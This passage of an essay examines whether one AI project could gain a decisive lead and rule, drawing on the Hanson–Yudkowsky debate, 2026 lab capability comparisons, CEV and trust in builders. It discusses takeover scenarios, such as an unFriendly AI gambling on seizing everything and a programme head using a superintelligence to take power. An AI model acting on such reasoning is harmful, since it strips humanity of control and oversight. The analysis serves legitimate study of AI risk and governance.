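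### Whether governments could act in time

Hibbard expected no serious political demand for regulation until machines showed real intelligence. Governments would then have to pass a law, set up an agency and find the outlaw projects before a machine could resist them. They could plausibly do this in twenty years, but not in a week. If machine intelligence rose that quickly, only the programmers would be able to decide, but that would not give them a better right to do so.

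A government that acts early still has to control its own project. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. Congress can order the agency to hand the machine over, but the agency can refuse, and the machine can defeat any soldiers the president sends. Hibbard's national project would have the same weakness, because a few people would be closest to the machine there too. His inspectors and design reviews could restrain them only before the machine became that powerful.

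His plan also leaves open which public decides. In 2003 Americans made up about 5% of the world's population, so an AI answerable to Congress would leave out nearly everyone CEV was meant to count. Hibbard called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem" and hoped that the democracies, being richer, would build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one, so he too was relying on the right people to build AI first. He proposed treaties to reduce this danger, but like current proposals for joint limits on AI, they require rival governments to agree while each still hopes to be first.

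## The first dispute: whether one project could get far enough ahead to rule

Hibbard's regulations would take years to pass and enforce, so they could work only if no project got far ahead in the meantime. The charge against the Institute also depends on whether one project can get far ahead. If none can, a small team's plan to settle everyone's future would fail, and would do no harm apart from the alarm that Hanson thought it might cause. If one can, somebody will hold the power to rule whatever the Institute does, unless governments stop every builder. Critics could still object to how the Institute's programmers meant to use that power, but could not blame them for its existence.

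### Smooth, steep or full of cliffs

In a comment under "Total Tech Wars", reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky described three possible technology landscapes. On a smooth landscape, nobody wins everything even if projects keep their discoveries secret. On a steep landscape, a project that shares nothing can pull ahead "via compound interest" and dominate the rest, but sharing prevents this. On a landscape with cliffs, or one where progress is hard to share, one project gets the option of taking over even if everyone tries to cooperate.

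| Landscape | If projects keep secrets | If projects share |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | The leader dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Cliffs | One project can take over | One project can still take over |

To illustrate the steep landscape, suppose two projects start out equally capable, and one improves by 10% a month and the other by 5%. After five years the faster one is about 16 times as capable. If they pool their discoveries, they improve at about the same rate and neither gets far ahead.

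Yudkowsky wrote that only the steep landscape allows self-fulfilling prophecies. There, a project that expects its rivals to hoard their results will hoard its own, and the hoarding produces the dominant winner they all feared. Suspicion can't produce such a winner on a smooth landscape, nor can trust prevent one on a landscape with cliffs. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. Hanson feared that talk of a winner-take-all race would create the race, but if Yudkowsky was right about AI, the talk did not create it. But people can also start a fight because they mistake a smooth landscape for one with cliffs, so Yudkowsky's point answers only part of Hanson's complaint.

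Two days earlier he had given an example of a cliff, in which one country is a day ahead of the others in building "researchers-on-a-chip", minds that run on computers, in a world that already has advanced nanotechnology. Within an hour these researchers might upgrade themselves to 100,000 times human speed, and within another hour to a million times. The remaining 22 hours of the lead would give them about 2,500 years of thinking time. The country could publish its method, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick for running minds ten times faster still.

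Yudkowsky's comparison of 10 for peaceful trade with 1,000 for taking everything concerned an unFriendly AI that already had a decisive lead. Even if a failed attempt to take everything left the AI with nothing, it would do better on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above 1%, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. This explains why such an AI would use its lead, but the lead itself is an assumption. The comparison also has little bearing on the Institute's programmers, who wanted to build an AI with quite different goals.

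Hanson replied that an AI that saw itself in a total war would of course fight rather than trade, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". He still wanted to know why one AI should get so far ahead. He wrote that Yudkowsky would need "a damn good additional argument" to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some sets of tools help people improve the tools in the set, as when computers help engineers design better computers. UberTool plans to take one such set and use its tools to improve one another again and again. It sells a few minor patents and keeps everything important to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

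Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and to say what would convince them that UberTool had even a tiny chance. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as important as the invention of animal or human brains. Hanson's list also included farming and industry, but Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard.

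The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of personal computing. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that built them. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Few people understood so early what computers could do, and his team used its own tools to make better ones. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without ever coming close to displacing anybody.

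Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. This was one reason Hanson expected gains to spread through an economy instead of staying with one team. He saw the same pattern in earlier transitions. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry won by much less. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily as people shared more standards.

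He allowed for exceptions. Brain emulation, meaning a computer model of a particular person's brain, was the largest disruption he thought more likely than not. He wrote that if one group made the last breakthrough when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it saw fit.

Yudkowsky thought the important difference between Engelbart and an AI was how directly their work improved their own abilities. Engelbart's team made better tools, but the people using them kept the same brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind. He believed this kind of feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson could not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

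Their disagreement was mainly about timing. In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson wrote that if an AI went from far below human intelligence to far above it in under a week, that would be much less time than one team's usual lead over another, and much less than others need to react. He asked whether an AI's makers could slow its growth as it approached human level, to see what its goals were. He also doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could summarise the abilities of very different AIs.

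He made much the same case in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he asked how "lumpy" progress is. Locomotives, for instance, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the largest single jumps account for a small part of the total improvement. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible, but that Yudkowsky and others overestimated its probability.

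### How far ahead the leaders are

By late 2026 no laboratory had publicly pulled far ahead of the others. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first at 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. An earlier Google model had reached only 157 in early September.

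A difference of three points is small. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, differ by about eight points. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for GPT-5.5 runs from about 155 to 166, so it isn't clear that a model scoring 169 is better than one scoring 166.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's delay from the first day a public proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Several major open-weight models had been two to six months behind when they came out.

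The average gap was four months in the first part of 2026, slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026). The gap is wider for cyberattack and defence, where a lead would matter most to anyone trying to disable rivals. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI safety institute estimated four to seven.

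The recent history of the leaders also bears on Yudkowsky's idea that one more discovery might carry a project over a cliff. A pseudonymous writer described that history in late 2026 in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI overtook its competitors and stayed ahead for a while. Anthropic's progress did not roughly double in speed until late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. OpenAI therefore had a valuable method about a year before a major rival, but its advantage was temporary.

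Companies stayed close to one another even though they did not share everything. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." When OpenAI published some of its own measurements in November, its chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

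If the landscape were very steep, that much secrecy should have produced a runaway winner by now. There isn't one, which suggests that either the landscape has been fairly smooth so far or ideas leak despite the secrecy, as Hanson expected. The secrecy is also far from complete, since companies sell access to their models and some give the models away.

But these comparisons cover only public models. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stressed that Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead of its public ones. A company could therefore have a longer lead than any public index shows, possibly without its rivals knowing.

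### How fast everyone is moving

Evidence about the speed of progress doesn't establish one project's lead, because every laboratory can double its pace while they all stay in the same order.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is mainly about speed. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

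Smaller studies also found that AI helped substantially. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to speed up a program for training models. People who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could produce, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

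AI is less useful for the parts of research that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. This unevenness supports Hanson's doubt about a single measure of "smarts", and it may limit how far AI can speed up its own development.

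The most dramatic figure comes from Pachocki's data on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) used results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling by about 2% a year to falling by about 14% a year.

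The measurement covers only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems, so it does not show that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same result on this measure but capability scores of 127 and 149. In a follow-up note, METR researchers tried to explain why the new trend did not appear in broader capability indices. They hypothesised that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

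The figure is also weak evidence about OpenAI's lead. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the curve falls steeply partly because OpenAI was catching up. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

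The cause of the recent acceleration is equally uncertain. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which was based on programming tasks with few attempts and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggested that Anthropic's speed-up in 2025 was probably the same change arriving late, rather than a result of AI helping with research. Each company had doubled its pace once, so the frontier as a whole was not moving four times as fast as before.

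### When speed becomes a lead

Faster progress could still let one project pull far ahead if the others do not speed up too. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If both projects double their speed but the follower stays three months behind on the calendar, the gap grows to six months of work at the old pace, which is an advantage but not obviously enough to rule the world.

If the leader alone doubles its speed because it keeps its best research AI private, then after a year it has made 24 months of progress while the follower has made 12, and the gap has grown from 3 months to 15. If the leader works ten times as fast, the gap after a year is 111 months, or more than nine years. A cliff of the kind Yudkowsky described could therefore come from a private speed-up that is large enough and lasts long enough, as well as from one brilliant discovery.

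The evidence so far mostly fits the shared case better. OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace, about a year apart. METR's pilot used publicly available models, so other companies could get much the same help. But a company can give its internal models far more computing power than outside customers can afford, and it may keep its best models internal for longer as they become more valuable for research.

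### Which expectations have fared better

Hanson's predictions about how progress spreads have held up better. Several large companies have stayed within months of each other, and the open-weight developers have followed them. There is also some support for his suspicion in 2008 that AI researchers overrated architecture, the basic design of a system. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. The experiments covered only the first stage of training small models, but they suggest that clever new designs were not the main source of progress.

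Hanson's specific predictions were less accurate. In 2008 he expected serious AI projects to import the knowledge in Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people had entered by hand. Companies instead trained their systems on huge amounts of ordinary text. In 2019 he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that estimate now looks far too long.

Yudkowsky was much closer to the truth about the importance of AI and its ability to speed up its own development. But the route he expected differs from what happened. Hanson's summary of his position describes that route in the most detail: a stupid AI makes itself smarter almost unnoticed, using new architectures that come from deep mathematical insight. The actual systems came from companies with huge computing budgets and millions of customers, under close public attention. A small nonprofit would now find it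 very hard to take the lead, so it is much less plausible that a handful of programmers could take over the world. The same charge could still be made against the leaders of a large company.

Neither man's view of the final stage has been properly tested yet. Yudkowsky's account allows for a long, slow beginning, so years of close competition do not refute it. Today's typical lead of a few months would matter little if the remaining rise in ability took many years, but would be decisive if it took a week. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling of pace within about a year, is faster than Hanson's earlier forecasts implied but far slower than the doubling of an AI's abilities in an hour that he found hard to believe.

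## The second dispute: whether choosing the procedure is itself a way of ruling

Even if one project gets far ahead, its AI works, and its programmers keep every promise, the programmers will still have written the procedure by which the AI finds out what humanity wants. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision", and that the programmers' choices would make huge differences whether they liked it or not. Hanson thought that even a very abstract choice remains the chooser's own. Neither man said exactly how much power the choice gives to the people who make it.

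### How the starting point can decide the end

Yudkowsky thought that because CEV can rewrite itself, any sensible starting definition of what people want might lead to the same final one. But he also thought that different starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each the best by its own standard.

A small example, not his, shows how. Suppose that 60% of a population, after as much reflection as anyone likes, wants decisions made by simple majority, and 40% wants to require two-thirds. If the programmers start with majority rule, the 40% are too few to change it. If they start with the two-thirds rule, the 60% are too few to change that. People want the same things in both cases, so the programmers' choice of starting rule decides which rule lasts.

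Yudkowsky was relaxed about this. He suggested that the AI might survey the possible starting and final definitions to see whether one clearly stood out. If several good ones remained, his answer was "Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable if the final definitions differ only in matters of taste, but less so if they differ over which beings have rights. The difference could also be permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that general AI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values exactly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

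The builder has to decide whose minds count. If he starts with the humans now alive, as Yudkowsky proposed, chimpanzees have no say in whether they are included later.

The builder also has to decide how far to extrapolate. Yudkowsky said he would accept a rule that extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree, as long as their long-distance selves do not object. Although the rule mentions no religion or party, somebody who believes that education makes people secular, or devout, can guess which way extrapolating further will move the result.

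The order of the steps matters too. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to ask first which of Fred's desires Fred would like it to count, and then what sort of AI Fred would want. The AI would have to start from the present Fred's idea of wisdom, work out how he would revise it if he knew more, and then repeat the step with the revised idea. Starting from what a wiser Fred would mean by "wiser" would be circular. If one order produced no agreement, Yudkowsky would let the AI try one other and then give up, rather than search through every possible order until one worked.

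In the comments under "The Bedrock of Fairness", Paul Gowder, a reader who knew the political philosophy literature, pressed Yudkowsky on such choices. Yudkowsky asked what that literature said about building a superintelligence that can answer moral questions only after somebody has specified exactly what to compute. He pointed out that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order. If 98% of humans would pick one order and call it uniquely correct, he asked, would that make it the rational one? If not, what procedure would decide? Gowder replied that if no procedure gave a justified answer, the question was "irreducibly social", and the builders could only follow what their own society accepted at the time. On his view, people have to settle part of the matter politically before the superintelligence can be built.

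Even looking for agreement favours some wishes over others. Yudkowsky observed that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, as do those of Indians and Pakistanis, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. He offered this as a reason to expect agreement, but it also means that the procedure favours universal goodwill over loyalty to one's own group. Many people would welcome that, though a nationalist would not consider the procedure neutral.

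A technical precaution can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to create conscious beings just to predict people, so it might have to model people more crudely. He worried that this restriction could bias the whole extrapolation, or prevent the AI from working out what people would decide about which simulations are conscious.

### Counting the influence in bits

Yudkowsky tried to quantify the programmers' influence. He thought that if the first attempt at CEV failed, they should have at least three tries, "equating to 1.6 bits of influence over the future". A bit is the information needed to pick one of two equally likely options. Picking one of N such options takes log<sub>2</sub>(N) bits, so picking one of three takes about 1.6.

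He wrote that a team should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen solutions looking for a good one, since a failed first try meant it had demanded too little of itself. He used "gerrymandering" for the narrower offence of flipping through acceptable solutions to find one that suited the searcher especially well. More tries make gerrymandering easier. Suppose one workable design in ten leads to a future the team privately prefers, and the team sees each result before deciding whether to stop. It then has a 27% chance of finding such a design in three tries and an 81% chance in sixteen.

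But the count starts only after somebody has chosen the options. Yudkowsky's ideas for the later tries included extrapolating an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of people in "the 99% niceness bracket". Neither would extrapolate the actual population, and somebody would have to define niceness. If there were 1,024 reasonable designs, picking the one to try first would take 10 bits, more than six times the allowance for all three tries.

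Those 10 bits give the programmers power only if they can foresee what each design would do. Yudkowsky joked that he would set the AI's random seeds, the arbitrary numbers a program starts from, by rolling thirteen dice, and auction the dice on eBay. Thirteen dice can fall in about 13 billion ways, which is nearly 34 bits. If the seeds changed humanity's future, the roll would have had an enormous effect, but it would not have let anyone rule, because nobody could have known which result favoured whom.

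The better a programmer can predict how the extrapolation distance affects the outcome, the closer he comes to being a dictator when he sets it. If he has no idea of the effect, his choice is close to a roll of the dice, but if he can predict it, he can steer the future without breaking Yudkowsky's rule against altering a *running* CEV.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how much is at stake. One bit can decide the colour of a door or whether humanity survives. The Last Judge returns one bit, so by this count he has less influence than a team with three tries, even though he can stop everything.

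A more useful test is whether the outcome would have been different if people with other values had built the machine.

### Fingerprints

Nate Soares of MIRI proposed something close to this test in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thought a small group might have to act to prevent a catastrophe, because no competent worldwide body existed to do it. But he thought it would be wrong for the group to decide directly how the future goes. It should make the world safe from destructive AI and then hand the larger questions to some process that allows moral growth. He asked readers to imagine the Romans fixing their morals in place two thousand years ago. He reported that researchers in his field often said "it shouldn't matter who does the job" if you do it correctly.

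One commenter called this "literally false", because human values do not all end up in the same place after reflection. The commenter compared people's moral views to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate. Somebody who has seen only the shared stretch can continue it in several ways, none of them neutral. The standards by which people judge a method of extrapolation are also preferences, so any choice of method will reflect the preferences of the people who made it. The commenter accepted this ("And that's fine!") but objected that Soares presented an ethical commitment to equality as though it were the absence of a commitment.

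A defender of the post expected people to agree, on reflection, about questions such as slavery. They might still disagree about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but individuals can settle that for themselves. The commenter answered that the bigger problem was that the *same* people can be extrapolated in many ways. Some may be about equally good, like a favourite stew and a thirty-course dinner, while others are bad. For example, a procedure that exposed the simulated people to extremely persuasive stimuli might change them in ways their real counterparts would reject.

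The commenter is right that no procedure is neutral, and Yudkowsky effectively concedes this in his remarks about different endpoints. But the values a procedure favours can be those of one team or of nearly everybody. A rule that torture needs a justification and kindness does not would favour some values, but few people could trace it to a particular group of programmers. The harder cases are rules that many thoughtful people would have set differently.

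### Whether fairness is only another preference

In Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Bedrock of Fairness" (July 2008), three people disagree about how to divide a pie. Yancy thinks that a third each is fair, Xannon thinks that the fair thing is to take everybody's idea of fairness equally into account, and Zaire wants more than a third. If every procedure expresses somebody's values, Zaire can say that equal shares are just what the others like. Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue against this kind of argument, and he restated his case more directly in "By Which It May Be Judged" (2012), where Zaire wants the whole pie.

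He argued that "fair" cannot mean whatever anybody calls fair, because that definition is circular, like saying that "Fzeem is what everyone thinks is fzeem". People can discuss fairness only because they already have something in mind, which has to do with equal division when nothing distinguishes three people's claims to a pie. If Zaire uses "fair" to mean that he gets everything, he is using the word for something else, not offering a rival theory of fairness. So Yancy is no more imposing a private taste than a mathematician who insists that two different numbers cannot have the same successor.

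Xannon's proposal sounds the most democratic and looks the most like CEV, but if the three carry it out by simply averaging their proposals, it rewards greed unless everyone is equally greedy. If Zaire asks for half while the other two propose equal shares, he gets about 39%. If he asks for everything, he gets about 56%. A reader called Peiter noticed that the others could protect themselves by raising their own claims to match his, which would bring everyone back to a third. Giving equal weight to all opinions is itself a rule of division, and people can't choose such a rule merely by counting opinions, because they would first have to agree on how to count them.

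There is some evidence that fairness is more than taste. Arguments rarely change people's favourite ice cream, but a commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Fairness*, a later discussion of the dialogue, pointed out that a good argument can convince people they were wrong about fairness, and that they then behave differently.

The argument works against Zaire, but the pie in the forest is an unusually easy case, as Yudkowsky said. He gave a harder one in which there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive. Equal shares would then kill them all, and he thought fairness called for a lottery. Readers of the 2008 dialogue raised other complications. One asked whether everyone on Earth should get an equal amount of insulin, or whether diabetics should get more. Another asked what would be fair if all three were poisoned and the only antidote was a whole pie.

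A reader called Constant objected that an edible pie must have a baker, who probably has a better claim to it than any of the finders. The objection matters for AI because a superintelligence would also have makers. Its investors and researchers could claim it because they built it, and everyone else could answer that they had borne the risk without being asked. Both are recognisable appeals to fairness, and neither side misuses the word as Zaire does. Yudkowsky's argument distinguishes a builder who is trying to be fair from one who wants the world for himself. It does not settle which of the procedures that honest people might call fair should be used, so a builder who is trying to be fair would have to make that choice for everyone.

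### Giving people less to fight over

Bostrom gave a more practical reason for a shared goal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a member of the Afghan Taliban arguing with a Swedish humanist. A compromise, such as letting girls go to school for only a few years, would please neither of them. But both might agree to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes, because each believes that people would come to share his or her view if they were better informed and less prejudiced. Yudkowsky's terrorists had reasoned the same way. Bostrom's example also suggests that enemies who would reject any compromise may still accept a procedure, since each can hope to win completely.

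He also argued that the universe holds so much that people would give up little by sharing it. He thought most people would rather be certain of owning one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of owning a billion. Both options average one galaxy, but the gamble leaves almost everyone with nothing. A project that promises to share can therefore offer its rivals far more than they could expect from a race.

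The galaxy argument is persuasive to people who mainly want things for themselves, but less so to people who care about what happens everywhere. Someone who cannot bear blasphemy, or the torture of captive minds, will not be content with a galaxy of his own while either continues in the next one.

The other argument holds only while nobody can predict the result, as Yudkowsky had conceded of his own version. Once researchers can predict that a long extrapolation favours the humanist and a short one the Taliban member, or the reverse, the two will have a reason to fight over how far to extrapolate. Builders could reduce the danger by fixing such settings before anybody can forecast their effects, but they would then commit everyone to settings whose consequences they did not understand.

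The programmers would still be choosing the procedure. Bostrom's reasons explain why other people might accept a procedure they did not write, which would weaken the charge considerably if those people were actually asked.

### Whether the distrust stops at machines

Yudkowsky wanted to include everybody because he did not trust any team's present values. In a 2024 series of essays, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how far such distrust should go. He gave the name "deep atheism" to the basic attitude that neither nature nor bare intelligence can be trusted to produce anything good. Someone with this attitude is likely to conclude that the right values must be in control.

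In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith used the Chinese terms yang for active control and yin for letting things be. He shared much of Yudkowsky's concern about AI, but he noticed that the people who fear the machine bear an awkward resemblance to it. They call it bad because it would use all the galaxies for its own purposes, while some of them hope to use the galaxies for good ones. In the most simplified version of this outlook, every agent is just a set of values with a certain amount of power, so the only thing wrong with the AI winning is that it has the wrong values. Carlsmith thought this left out much of what people had learned from dictators such as Stalin, and the traditions of individual rights, pluralism, and checks and balances that developed partly in response.

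He also described how the builder of a superintelligence might lose a common reason for giving up power. An ordinary person can step aside for Abraham Lincoln because Lincoln is wiser. But if AI could make both of them as wise as they liked, they would differ importantly only in their basic values, and people tend to trust their own.

The next essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, examines Hanson's claim that fear of AI is largely a prejudice against different minds. Hanson argues that human values have also changed enormously, mostly through competition and chance, and will keep changing even without AI. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that AIs trained for useful work would have humanlike values, or that the law would still restrain them once they held most of the hard power. But he takes the point about future humans seriously. If their values would drift until the world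 they made was worthless by present standards, anyone who cares about the future has the same reason to steer them as to steer machines.

Hanson warned against fixing future values by pointing out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix everyone's values. Carlsmith answered that almost any beings, including ones that loved suffering, would be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they had not fixed everyone's values. If somebody could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have failed by his own standards if he had prevented its abolition. That reply supports a procedure like CEV, which tries to find out what people would accept on reflection. It is not reassuring if, as Hanson believes, reflection had little to do with why values changed. Carlsmith did not conclude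 that anyone should control future people. He thought the idea should make people uncomfortable, and that those who work on AI should keep that discomfort in mind.

*Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, a later commentary, describes how Carlsmith took the reasoning a step further. If slightly wrong values in a superintelligence would ruin the future, the differences between people's values might ruin it too. A builder who believed this would have a strong reason to extrapolate only his own values.

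Soares thought the temptation was small. He guessed that his own extrapolated wishes would choose to run CEV for all humanity, and that any remaining difference would be minor. If so, a builder gives up almost nothing by including everyone. But if Soares is wrong, the promise to include everyone will require a sacrifice only when the builder is most convinced that other people's values are bad.

In both cases, the question of authority that *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* raised would remain. Even if every team on Earth would have built the same machine, making the decision harmless, the others might still object that one team had decided for them.

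### Doing nothing, dividing power or waiting for consent

The builder could try to avoid the problem by not building. He would not shape the future himself, but it would then depend on the next builder or, if there is none, on the competition and chance that Hanson describes. Soares rejected this option because he expected the world to end, so the strength of his reason depends on that forecast. If progress is gradual and no single project can take over, a builder who holds back loses much less, and other people gain time to choose.

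Dividing power has a longer tradition behind it. Carlsmith discusses the writer Scott Alexander, who described a choice between two evils. People risk another Stalin if one authority coordinates everything, but without any authority, competition may force everybody to sacrifice what they value to survive. Alexander ended by hoping for a single "Gardener" over the whole universe, though he admitted that the problem was very hard.

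Dividing power also requires a procedure, because somebody has to decide how many shares there are, who holds them, what the holders may do within their own territory and who will stop them if they go too far. But rivals can object to a bad rule while they still have the strength to resist it, and one holder's mistake need not bind the others. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that AIs need not unite against humans, just as clever people do not band together against everyone else. Another agreed that a takeover would be less likely if many of the AIs were reliably on humanity's side. Otherwise, he thought, the outcome for humans might be much the same even if the AIs never united.

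Waiting for consent is the only one of these options that directly answers the complaint that nobody appointed the programmers, but it still requires a rule for what counts as consent. If everyone must agree, each of eight billion people has a veto, and even 99.9% approval would leave eight million opposed. If a majority is enough, somebody has still chosen majority rule. Soares thought a worldwide popular vote to fix every aspect of the future at once would be a disaster. A vote on whether to begin at all would be more realistic, especially if people could change their minds later.

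Getting consent also takes time, and someone may act before the others agree. One reader of "The Bedrock of Fairness", a dialogue about dividing a pie, had expected it to end with Zaire taking half the pie while Xannon and Yancy were still talking. Waiting for consent works only if somebody can restrain those who won't wait, which is why Hibbard wanted inspectors and treaties before anyone built a powerful AI.

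Soares's plan to remove the danger first and leave the permanent decisions until later is meant to gain that time. A procedure that people can still change is much less like ruling than one they cannot. But removing the danger would require a group with extraordinary power. Yudkowsky's illustration was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said he did not advocate it. Carlsmith asked what else a group with that much power could do. During the interval, the group would be ruling in the ordinary sense, and it would also decide when the interval ended.

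## The third dispute: whether outsiders could trust the promise

A group that promises to hold power only temporarily is asking everyone else to believe that it is sincere and will stay sincere once nobody can stop it. The Singularity Institute asked outsiders to believe much the same thing. They could read its plan but could not verify the programmers' intentions, and few could have understood the finished code. The off switch and the Last Judge would restrain the programmers only if the programmers actually installed them.

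During the 2008 debate, Shulman described how a firm in such a race could borrow money to start an intelligence explosion by offering lenders absurdly high interest. If it succeeded, no court could make it pay, and the lenders would have to rely on "the honor of the debtor". The rest of humanity would be in the same position, except that it had never agreed to the loan. Shulman thought that when a winner-take-all technology is in sight, people need either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leading developer's motives, and he preferred treaties.

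### Lord Acton's saying

Chris, the reader who expected a tyrant to capture any singleton, cited Lord Acton, the Victorian historian who wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Chris thought that putting a group in charge would not help, because its members would fight over who controlled it. Yudkowsky replied that "Acton is for humans". He thought humans had evolved the tendency to be corrupted, and that it would not appear by itself in a Friendly AI. But he conceded that it was not simple to trust the people who set the AI up, who, by his own theory, could be corrupted because they were human.

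He had published that theory in October 2008. Among our ancestors, a man who used power to take more wives and feed his children better left more descendants. Announcing this plan would not have won him power, and humans are imperfect liars. Yudkowsky suggested that evolution therefore favoured young rebels who honestly believe that the old chiefs are corrupt and that the tribe needs new leaders. The rebel discovers only after winning that he enjoys power and feels he deserves some reward for his trouble. His post the next day, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, makes the general point that people may sincerely act for the good of others while other evolved tendencies turn those acts to their own benefit.

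If he was right, sincerity is poor evidence of how somebody will behave later. The young rebel has no plan to become a tyrant, and so would pass a perfect lie detector test.

Yudkowsky had noticed the temptation in himself. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he drafted his own account and realised that he could make the reporter look bad without being challenged. The thought alone gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to subside. He concluded that someone who resists such a feeling should look for ways to avoid seizing power, rather than decide that he can now safely be a wise tyrant. He allowed that seizing power might in theory be a person's only ethical choice, but said there would be "a large burden of skepticism to overcome".

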